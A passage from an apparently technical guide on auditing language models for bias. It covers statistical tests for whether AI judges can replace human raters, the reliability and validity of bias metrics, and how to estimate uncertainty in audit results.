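The test is too lenient when one label is rare. For example, three experts might agree perfectly on 100 comments, 10 of them toxic, while a judge flags none. Whichever expert the auditor leaves out, the judge would tie on the 90 harmless comments and lose on the 10 toxic ones, so $\rho^f$ would be 90% and $\rho^h$ would be 100%. With the allowance for experts, the judge only has to exceed 80%, so it would win against all three experts and pass, even though its kappa with each of them is 0.

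Calderon and colleagues propose correcting this flaw by weighting each item inversely to how common its majority label is, so that the 10 toxic comments together count as much as the 90 harmless ones. The judge's $\rho^f$ then falls to 50%, and the judge fails the test. Serious bias is rare in many audits, so auditors should normally apply this correction.

Minority views are harder to handle because, as Calderon and colleagues prove, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score. Suppose one of five raters belongs to the group that a comment insults, and only that rater calls it offensive. When the auditor compares that rater and the judge with the other four raters, a judge that answers "not offensive" matches all four and the rater matches none, so the comment counts in the judge's favour. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to raters from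 minority groups or to items that a single rater flags, but the auditor has to make a moral judgement about how much.

#### Results by question

In the ten datasets, whether a model passed depended on the question as much as on the model. In one dataset, raters used ten questions to judge how well chatbots support queer teenagers. GPT-4o beat three of the four raters overall. Every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four other questions, often ones that needed more emotional or contextual understanding. An auditor who rates replies on several criteria should therefore test the judge on each one.

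Careless raters agree poorly with one another, which can make it easier for an AI judge to beat them. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the human raters agree, and to use a small allowance and more items if agreement is low.

### When raters do not share the same items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate the whole sample, which crowdsourced data rarely provide. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, replace the comparison between individuals with a comparison between panels. Their test needs at least three human ratings per item but not the raters' identities. It works as follows:

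1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, of the same size as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human ratings. These make up the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the judge's. This gives a mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel ($R_h$) and for the mixed panel ($R_m$).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if $R_m + \varepsilon$ exceeds $R_h$ in at least 95% of the repetitions.

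For panels of three, the allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

If the human raters' alpha is 0.80, the allowance is 0.02, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.78. At a human alpha of 0.40, the allowance rises to 0.06 and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34. The test is therefore more forgiving on subjective tasks, where people agree less.

Omar and colleagues used simulated data to choose the factor of 0.1, so they knew the right answers and could make the judge more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. On yes-or-no questions, it accepted only 82% of the better judges even with 200 items. A judge that fails the test on a small sample may therefore have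 failed only because there were too few items.

The study then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The results depended most on the dataset. All the judges passed on restaurant ratings, and none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. One image dataset had known right answers, so the test could be checked against the judges' accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good support for the test, but naming the object in a photograph is very different from judging bias.

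#### Low human agreement and shared errors

The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so a useless judge can pass when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when the human raters' alpha was above 0.1. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2. The 350 chatbot conversations in DICES just meet this condition, with an alpha of 0.20.

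The test also cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. If they all take a phrase from an unfamiliar dialect for an insult, replacing a rater with the judge leaves the panel's agreement unchanged. When Omar and colleagues simulated raters and judges that leaned towards the same wrong answers, judges that made more mistakes than the raters still passed only 2% of the time. But a judge with exactly the raters' prejudices would pass, and an auditor could find this out only by comparing both with a standard from outside the panel.

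#### Passing overall and failing in one group

An AI judge can pass the test by following the largest group of raters. In simulations where a large and a small group of raters judged by different standards, a judge that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated the panel.

Omar and colleagues repeated the test in DICES within 13 groups of raters defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four judges that had passed with all the raters together, only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra failed only among Latine raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna failed in that group and two others.

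This is more a warning about pooled tests than firm evidence against the three models. They missed the threshold only narrowly, and a judge that takes 13 tests has many chances to fail one. If the tests were independent and the judge had a 95% chance of passing each, it would pass all 13 only about half the time. The test for Latine raters also had the smallest allowance, because agreement among those raters was high. However, each judge used the prompt that had worked best for it, which makes the results slightly too favourable. An auditor should choose the prompt using separate items.

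### Why a judge can seem better than people

Reports sometimes claim that an AI judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. A judge can get this result even if it is worse than a typical rater, because auditors usually compare it with the average or median of several ratings, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. They usually measure human agreement between one person and another, so both raters' quirks lower it.

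If any two raters' scores correlate at $r$, then one rater's scores correlate with the average of $k$ other raters at

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\;r}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If the correlation between two individual raters is $r$ = 0.50, the correlation between one rater and the average of five others is about 0.65. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with that average therefore looks better than people if the auditor compares it with 0.50, but it is worse than a person measured against the same average.

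*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of human baseline matters when comparing an AI judge with human raters. Its data come from software engineering, where people rated code summaries, messages explaining code changes, and the readability of code. The statistical problem would be the same for ratings of bias, although its size could differ. On readability, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine raters, while the raters' alpha with one another was only 0.23, so the judge appeared to do better than people. However, the *held-out-human baseline*, which compares each rater's scores with the median of the other raters, was 0.40. The judge scored 0.12 below this baseline, though the difference was not statistically significant.

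#### Grouping items by consensus

A single figure also mixes items that everyone agrees on with items that divide people. In their 2025 paper *Beyond Correlation*, which He and colleagues build on, Elangovan and colleagues proposed sorting items by how well people agree and scoring the judge separately on each group. Sorting reveals a pattern that a single figure hides, but it makes the comparison between judges and people even more misleading, because judges seem to beat people by the most on disputed items.

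One set of scores concerned how well 400 messages explained the reason for a change to code. On half of the messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points. The alphas on those messages were:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six raters | 0.63 |
| Raters with one another | 0.40 |
| One rater with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's lead over people shrinks from 0.24 (before rounding) to 0.06, which is not significant.

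Even the held-out-human baseline is unfair to people on disputed items, because the auditor has picked those items precisely because these raters disagreed on them. Some of that disagreement is bad luck, such as a rater misreading a message, and the judge had no part in it. He and colleagues use two controls for this:

- In the **split-panel control**, three raters determine which items count as disputed, and the other three supply the ratings for the comparison. On the disputed messages, this reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.
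- In the **human-only control**, a person takes the judge's place, and the remaining raters determine which items are disputed. Any lead for this person must come from the selection of items.

On Java code summaries on which all three raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out-human baseline by 0.43. In the human-only control, a person took GPT-4-turbo's place and led by 0.48, although nobody would conclude that this rater was better than the others. For Python code, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 and the person by 0.39.

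Across all items, the original judges scored below the held-out-human baseline on every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. People also scored higher than the judge, by 0.04 to 0.31, when the comparison used one rater at a time rather than a median.

#### Human-Ceiling Agreement

He and colleagues also propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), for ranking judges. It is 0 for a judge that answers at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to the raters as they are to one another. For each item $i$, the auditor computes the average distance between two raters ($C_i$), between the judge and a rater ($D_i$), and between a random score and a rater ($D_i^{rnd}$). The random scores follow the overall frequencies of the human ratings. Then

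$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{rnd} - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{rnd} - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; D_i^{rnd} - C_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is large when people agree and zero when they are no closer to one another than to random scores. Take three replies that people rated for bias from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common in the whole dataset:

| Human ratings | $C_i$ | $D_i^{rnd}$ | Weight | Judge's rating | $D_i$ |
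|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The score is (2 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.93)/(2 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 0.60) = 2.56/4.36 = 0.59, which puts the judge 59% of the way from random answers to human agreement.

The weights suit a task in which disagreement is mostly noise, but in a fairness audit they can hide the cases that matter. Suppose four raters give a reply a 1, and the fifth, who belongs to the group it describes, gives it a 5. With the same random scores, this reply gets a weight of 0.4, a fifth of what a unanimous reply gets. A judge that also answers 1 differs from the raters by 0.8 points on average, while the raters differ from one another by 1.6, so the judge appears to agree with the raters more closely than they agree among themselves. He et al. warn that a score above 1 does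 not necessarily mean more accurate judgement, and they recommend reporting the results for each level of consensus alongside HCA.

### The case for AI raters

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that a judge's disagreement with people should not automatically count as the judge's error. Across the 14 political science studies that the researchers repeated, all but the oldest of the 13 models agreed with three PhD students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Each comparison paired one model with one person, which avoids the smoothed labels that make a judge look better. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the students less than the models did. An auditor who could otherwise only use untrained crowdworkers might therefore get better ratings from a model.

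Models also had trouble with the same texts as people. The researchers held out one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, the models matched the held-out student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not. The instructions were often the cause. For one study, the researchers rewrote the coding rules to define the category better and to cover mixed cases. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, although two small models got worse. Before rejecting an AI judge, an auditor should check whether the human raters understood the task.

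These results are hard to extend to a fairness audit, however. The three students had no training for the task and did not discuss difficult cases. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more closely, setting a higher bar for the models. Three students are also too few, and these three too alike, to show whether a model matches some groups' judgements more closely than others'. The crowdworkers for each study saw only 20 texts, half chosen because the models agreed most on them and half because the models agreed least.

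In the software engineering results, by contrast, people did better than the AI judges. Each result could be right for its own task, since one study used yes-or-no labels and the other used graded scores. Neither study supports replacing human raters in general. Omar and colleagues also found that results depended on the task across 20 datasets.

*Observational Equivalence* suggests using disagreement between several models to decide which texts people should review. This takes little extra work and directs reviewers to difficult cases. It would miss cases where all the models make the same mistake, so people should still review some of the texts on which the models agree.

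### A rule for accepting a judge

"Group" can mean the people a reply is about or the people who rate it, and an AI judge can be inaccurate for either kind of group. It might miss insults to Muslims, or it might match young raters' views of an insult but not older raters'. The following rule covers both kinds, and it adds to the published tests by directly checking the group difference that the audit is meant to measure.

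1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the judge's model and prompt, the groups, the allowance and the number of items before comparing any ratings.
2. **Sample each group separately.** For every group that the replies are about, draw at least 100 replies at random, or more for yes-or-no questions. Get at least three ratings per reply from each group of raters whose views the audit has to represent. Let raters accept more than one answer, since forced choices can favour the wrong judge, as Guerdan and colleagues showed.
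3. **Check that people agree.** If people's alpha is below 0.2 in any group, improve the instructions and collect new ratings. If it stays below 0.2, don't use a pass as evidence for the judge.
4. **Run the replacement test within each group and for each criterion.** Use the alternative annotator test if the raters shared the items and AltRA-Test if they did not, and correct for the number of tests. If one label is rare, weight the items or report how many of the rare cases the judge finds.
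5. **Compare the group differences.** Compute the difference between groups from the human ratings and again from the judge's ratings of the same replies. Reject the judge if the two differ by more than a limit set in advance.
6. **Compare like with like.** If the report sets the judge's agreement next to human agreement, use the held-out-human baseline, and show disputed items separately.

The judge in the table of ten replies would fail the fifth step. Despite its rank correlation of 0.95, its error of 1.0 would be more than three times a limit of 0.3 points. The limit should depend on how large a difference would change the audit's verdict.

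Under the rule, an audit that compares replies about four groups and needs one panel of raters requires at least 1,200 human ratings. At two minutes each, these take 40 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for three people to rate all 20,000 replies. The workload multiplies if the audit has to represent several groups of raters, so auditors with small budgets may have to limit their claims to fewer groups.

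If a judge passes for some groups but fails for others, the auditor should have people rate a sample from every group, and either compare the groups on those ratings alone or use them to correct the judge's averages. Using people only for the groups where the judge failed would make the comparison between groups unreliable, because people and judges may use the scale differently. In the study of bias-eliciting questions, people gave mildly biased replies higher scores than the judge did, so a group rated by people could look worse than an identical group rated by the judge.

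## Checking that a score is stable and measures what it claims

If a loan model rejects everyone, the gap between its approval rates for men and women will be zero every time an auditor repeats the test, but that is not evidence that its decisions are fair.

*Reliability* means that a score stays about the same when the auditor repeats the measurement or changes something that shouldn't matter. *Validity* means that the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from the score. An unreliable score can't be valid, but as the loan model shows, a reliable one can still be invalid. An auditor can test reliability and several kinds of validity:

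| Property | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score repeat? | Rerun or reword the test, or use new items |
| Content validity | Does the test cover the concept? | Compare the items with the decisions and groups at issue |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing? | Score several models with both measures |
| Structural validity | Do the answers relate to one another as people's do? | Compare the correlations between items |
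| Predictive validity | Does the score predict behaviour in use? | Compare it with decisions in the application |

### Whether the score repeats

Researchers often give a model an opinion survey and report which country's people it resembles. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

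One assumption is *stability*, meaning that the result doesn't depend on how the auditor presents the questions. Khan and colleagues took 180 survey questions and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. That is about a third of a step per question on a four-point scale. Format can therefore matter more than the national differences the survey is meant to detect. This doesn't show that people would be steadier, because the order of options influences them too.

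The results were also unstable when the models rated job applications. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which version they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Another assumption, *extrapolation*, is that a model that resembles a culture on a few issues will resemble it on others. Researchers had models answer a survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by the models' answers. Groupings based on one or two cultural dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real survey data from those countries, so the problem lies partly in culture itself. A fairness auditor who generalises from hiring to lending takes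 a similar risk.

The last assumption is steerability, which the researchers tested by asking the models to answer as people from a given country. On average, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. Using software to optimise the prompt with human data reduced this ratio to 1.94. If the country answers are averages, rounding could explain much of the lower figure. Two countries that average 0.45 and 0.50 on a question are 0.05 apart, but the closest single option to 0.45 on a four-point scale is 0.33, which is 0.12 away.

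Khan and colleagues also show how one design choice can create a finding. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no bias, since a product might force it to choose. An auditor should use the format that the product uses and report at least one alternative.

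### Comparing noise with the difference of interest

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, turned this concern into a number. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. For each model and question, they computed

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions. $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio exceeds 1, a single run can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

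The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

The same check works for a fairness score. Suppose five hiring models favour men by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percentage points, which gives a standard deviation of 2 points between models. If one model's gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across reruns and 2 points across rewordings, its ratio is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so the auditor shouldn't rank that model on a single run.

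If the two sources of noise are independent, adding their standard deviations overstates the total noise. The combined standard deviation is then √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 points, and the ratio is 1.1. Averaging the gap over ten rewordings, with one run each, reduces the noise to about 0.7 points and the ratio to 0.35. This assumes that the rewordings are representative of the prompts the product will receive.

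The ratio also depends on which models are in the comparison. If the auditor adds a sixth model with a gap of 30 points, the standard deviation between models rises to 9.5, and the first model's ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.3, although its answers are as noisy as before. If the audit has a pass mark, it is better to compare the noise with the model's distance from that mark. For a limit of 5 points and a gap of 6, the noise has to be well below 1 point.

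Two of Nguyen and Ahmad's results show that a summary can hide unstable answers. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio across models was only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the same question under all 30 versions of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded such refusals because counting them as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly reliable.

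Nguyen and Ahmad say their ratio checks only reliability. A model could give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting any culture.

### When the scoring program causes the noise

Some apparent instability comes from the program that reads the answers. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest, without direct evidence, that GPT-4o may have varied its phrasing more and that their program could have counted these variations as different answers.

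*Flaw or Artifact?* tested this explanation on six sets of questions with known answers. The researchers gave seven models each question in 12 prompt formats. They first scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, such as searching for a fixed phrase or comparing the probabilities of the options. They also used an AI judge that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across formats under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The AI judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different formats from 0.30 to 0.92.

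An AI judge could have produced this stability by being too lenient, so the researchers had three students check 3,600 of the answers, for 10,800 labels in total. The judge's verdicts agreed with the students' majority vote at a kappa of 0.92. But comparing an answer with a known correct one is much easier than rating bias, so this agreement doesn't validate AI judges for fairness.

The students' labels also show that some of the sensitivity to format was real. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 formats and wrong under others. On the hardest science questions, the share was 48%. Such changes matter if each answer is a decision about a person.

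In a hiring audit, a program that searches a model's answers for "A" or "B" would miss "I would hire Maria". If the model phrases its choices differently for women and men, the program can create a gap between the groups or hide one. An auditor can catch this by having people read about 50 raw answers, including refusals, for each group and prompt format, and comparing their results with the program's.

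### Whether the test covers the concept

Bias can affect who gets a job, how a letter describes someone and which comments a platform removes, but developers often test only a small part of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined recent commercial model releases, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every release that reported bias results used a test called BBQ, either alone or with one other bias measure. BBQ asks questions about people from different groups, including some that can't be answered from the text provided, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype.

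Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found that ambiguous BBQ questions no longer reveal much about leading models. They ran ten bias tests, adapted from published ones, on ten models. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender and occupation, the models nearly always answered "unknown", and GPT-5.2's bias score was 0.00. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between equally qualified men and women for a job, it scored −0.62, where −1 would mean always choosing the woman.

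A good BBQ score doesn't rule out bias in hiring. To check coverage, an auditor can list the decisions the product makes and the groups they affect, then mark which ones the test items cover. People who know the application should review the list, because the auditor may miss the same harms that the test's designers missed.

### Whether different metrics agree

If two metrics measure the same bias, models that score badly on one should tend to score badly on the other. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido et al., 2024) tested this with three metrics, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST. Each gives a model the start of a text about a social group and examines the continuation. Across ten models, the correlation between metrics was only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias.

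Zayed and colleagues give six reasons:

- **Sentence structure.** Active and passive sentences can lead to different continuations.
- **Choice of words.** So can synonyms, such as "America" and "the U.S."
- **Source of the prompts.** A model may react differently to text that resembles its training data.
- **Definition of bias.** HONEST counts hurtful words, while BOLD uses several measures, including toxicity and sentiment.
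- **Tone of the prompts.** Some prompts are more likely than others to provoke a hurtful reply.
- **Choice of groups.** For gender, BOLD covers American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also covers transgender and non-binary people.

The first three could make even a single metric unstable. Differences in the definition of bias or the choice of groups could instead make two accurate metrics disagree.

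#### What CAIRO changed

The researchers then developed CAIRO (Correlated Fairness Output), a method for making the metrics agree. They first gave all three metrics the same definition of bias, based on how far the toxicity of the continuations about each group differs from the average over groups:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_s |\bar{t} - t_s|$$

If the toxicity scores for three groups are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.22, the average is 0.14 and the bias is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16. The researchers had three language models write five paraphrases each of the original prompts. They computed the bias scores for many combinations of these 15 versions and kept those with the highest correlation between metrics, which rose to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion.

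These correlations don't validate the metrics, because the method selected prompts that produced high correlations. There are 6,435 ways to choose 7 of 15 paraphrases, and millions of pairs if each metric can use its own combination. With only ten models, two unrelated metrics would reach a correlation of 0.90 about twice in 10,000 independent tries. The combinations overlap, so the tries aren't independent, but a search this large can still find high correlations by chance. The correlation didn't rise in the same way when the researchers averaged over all combinations instead of picking the best, which suggests that selection caused most of the rise.

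Using the same groups in both metrics also raised the correlation, and that change is easier to defend because the reason for it doesn't depend on the result. An auditor could test the selected prompts by choosing them on one set of models and computing the correlation on another. Even then, as Zayed and colleagues acknowledge, metrics that agree may all measure the wrong thing. The ten models were also small and old, from GPT-2 to models with a few billion parameters.

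#### Ten tests on current models

Guey and colleagues found similar disagreement on much newer models. Eight of their ten tests detected gender bias, but the tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. *Kendall's W*, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.07 (p = 0.83).

The tests rank the models differently either because they measure different things or because each test is too noisy to rank such similar models. To measure the noise, Guey and colleagues split each test's items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. The agreement between halves, called *split-half reliability*, was at most 0.57 after correcting for the halves' shorter length. They then added six weaker models to create larger differences between models. The reliability of one test, Marked Personas, rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still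 ranked the models differently. The researchers therefore think it more likely that the tests measure different things.

Noise could still explain a good part of the disagreement. Even if two tests measure the same thing, the expected correlation between their scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With the weaker models included, BiasLab, a test of agreement with mirrored statements, had a reliability of 0.22, so its expected correlation with Marked Personas would be at most √(0.71 × 0.22) ≈ 0.40. The researchers also didn't run their two most reliable tests on the weaker models.

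The tests also disagree on the direction of the bias, which is stronger evidence that they measure different things. Models mostly favoured women when they chose between candidates, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote free descriptions of people or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. In a version about social class, models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions, while their free descriptions leaned slightly towards the class stereotype. The same model could therefore look biased in opposite directions depending on whether the auditor asks it to decide or to write.

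More items would reduce the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the number of raters needed for a reliable average, can also give the number of test items. To raise reliability from $r$ to $r^*$, the auditor has to multiply the number of items by

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

Marked Personas had 40 items and a reliability of 0.39 on the leading models. It would need about 248 items to reach 0.80. To reach the same level, the hiring test would need 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are very uncertain. Adding items also would not make tests agree if they measure different things.

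### Plausible answers with the wrong relations

An auditor who uses a model to simulate human raters also needs to check how its answers relate to one another. Suppose four people rate, from 1 to 5, how offensive a comment is and how much they want it removed:

| Rater | Offensive | Remove (people) | Remove (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

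People and the model give the same four ratings on removal, so the averages and distributions match. But the correlation between offence and removal is 0.1 for people and 1 for the model. An auditor who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that people want a comment removed because it offends them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, looked for this problem in a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. In August 2026, they reported results from 37 models that had answered as 100 of these employees, based on details such as age, education and job.

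The models answered consistently when the researchers repeated the survey 20 times for 30 of the employees. Their median retest reliability was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. But when the researchers described each employee in a paragraph instead of a list, the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.51 with the old one.

The models' answers were also too coherent. The survey has separate scales for related ideas, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the models' answers, 67% of the pairs of scales failed a standard test of whether they were distinct, compared with 33% in people's answers. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model reduces the profile to a single type, such as "hardworking", and answers every question to fit it. The models' answers also showed clear indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another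 through a third, on four of seven paths where people's answers showed none.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several comparisons into one similarity score, covering the distribution of answers, the correlations between them, group differences and other relations. They also scored some answers that no language model had produced:

| Source of the answers | Similarity to the 263 employees |
|---|---|
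| The same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Random draws from people's answers to each question | 0.44 |

The statistical model, called a Gaussian copula, reproduces how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate, without using the text of the questions. The best language model only equalled it. Plausible answers aren't enough, because the random draws matched the distribution of answers almost perfectly (0.997 out of 1) but reproduced almost none of the correlations (0.01).

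#### The October follow-up

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the study to 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of text. In five of ten product lines, the latest model scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance variation would explain, and it did not score clearly higher in any of the ten.

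The way researchers turned probabilities into answers changed the results. One decision model, Jev 1.13, scored 0.68 when they rounded its average rating and 0.79 when they took its most probable answer. Those scores would place it 27th and 5th among the 47 ordinary models. Researchers who choose the method after seeing the scores can make a model look much better.

The follow-up also revealed a problem with the similarity score. The statistical model had an advantage in the first comparison because the 163 people used to fit it were also part of the group it was compared with. When the researchers compared against only the 100 employees, the statistical model averaged 0.75, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best language model scored 0.84. Eight models scored higher than the average sample of real people.

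That doesn't make the models more humanlike than people, because some parts of the score, such as differences between groups, varied a lot even between two samples of 100 people. Real people scored 0.99 on the distribution of answers, which is more stable, and no language model exceeded 0.90. An auditor should report the unstable parts separately and always score a second human sample, because without one a model's 0.84 has no clear meaning.

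### Whether bias scores predict decisions

Many early bias metrics examined a model's internal representation of words, for example whether "engineer" was closer to "he" than to "she". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared such metrics with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and settings, and found no correlation that held across settings.

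*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that look for bias in a model's internal activity worked perfectly on counterfactual pairs but scored only 0.55 to 0.75 (chance is 0.5) on realistic text. A metric validated on clean test sentences may therefore miss bias in ordinary use.

Questionnaires written for people have a similar problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. It compared each model's scores with its behaviour in matching tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but less so when they reversed the answer options. The tests also correlated with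 one another as theory predicts. But none of them predicted behaviour in the matching task, and for sexism and racism the correlation was sometimes negative, so a model that rejected sexist statements could still write more stereotyped letters than one that accepted them.

The newest of these tests, from August 2026, separates what a model associates with a name from how the name affects its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames that signal an elite background. Eight models first estimated the social status of people with these surnames. They then scored candidates who had the same qualifications but different surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

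Most models clearly associated the elite surnames with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its decisions, like those of four other models, were practically the same for both. Across the eight models, the correlation between strength of association and bias in decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

This result is weak evidence that associations never predict decisions. With eight models, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also showed little bias for the associations to predict, perhaps because every profile contained clear evidence about the candidate. The association might matter more when that evidence is missing. The study does show that a strong association can exist without a noticeable effect on decisions, so an auditor can't infer one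 from the other.

These newer tests still measure simulated decisions and advice, not whether people lose jobs or choose worse neighbourhoods as a result. For a product that ranks job applicants, the closest practical test of harm is to run the product on matched applications and record who reaches the shortlist. An auditor who wants to use a cheaper score afterwards can check it against the shortlist results to see whether it identifies the same applications, or at least the same groups, as disadvantaged.

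## Estimating the uncertainty of a result and how long it holds

Even a score that measures the right thing is an estimate. An auditor might find harmful replies to 9% of group A's questions and 15% of group B's after testing only some of the questions people might ask, with a few of the possible raters, in one week. Another auditor with other questions and raters would get a somewhat different gap. The provider may have replaced the model by the following year.

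A *95% confidence interval* describes how much the measured gap could vary between repeated audits. If many auditors repeated the whole procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap.

### What a bootstrap over items leaves out

The result depends on the items, the raters, the run of the model and the wording of the prompt. Auditors often compute an interval with a *bootstrap* over items. They draw items at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new test of the same size. They then recompute the gap on the new test, repeat both steps a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recomputed gaps.

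Resampling the test items captures noise that varies from item to item, such as a misread reply or an unlucky random output. It misses anything that affects all the items together, because every resampled test contains the same influence. Examples are the prompt's wording, the conditions on the day of the run and, if the same people rated everything, their general strictness.

Suppose five raters judge the same 400 replies and find 6%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 17% of them harmful, an average of 10%. Bootstrapping the replies gives a margin of error of at most 2.9 percentage points either way. But the raters' rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the average of a new panel of five would typically differ by another 4.2/√5 ≈ 1.9 points. Including this variation between raters raises the margin to as much as 4.7 points. The auditor can account for it by resampling the raters as well as the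 replies, though five raters are too few for a precise result.

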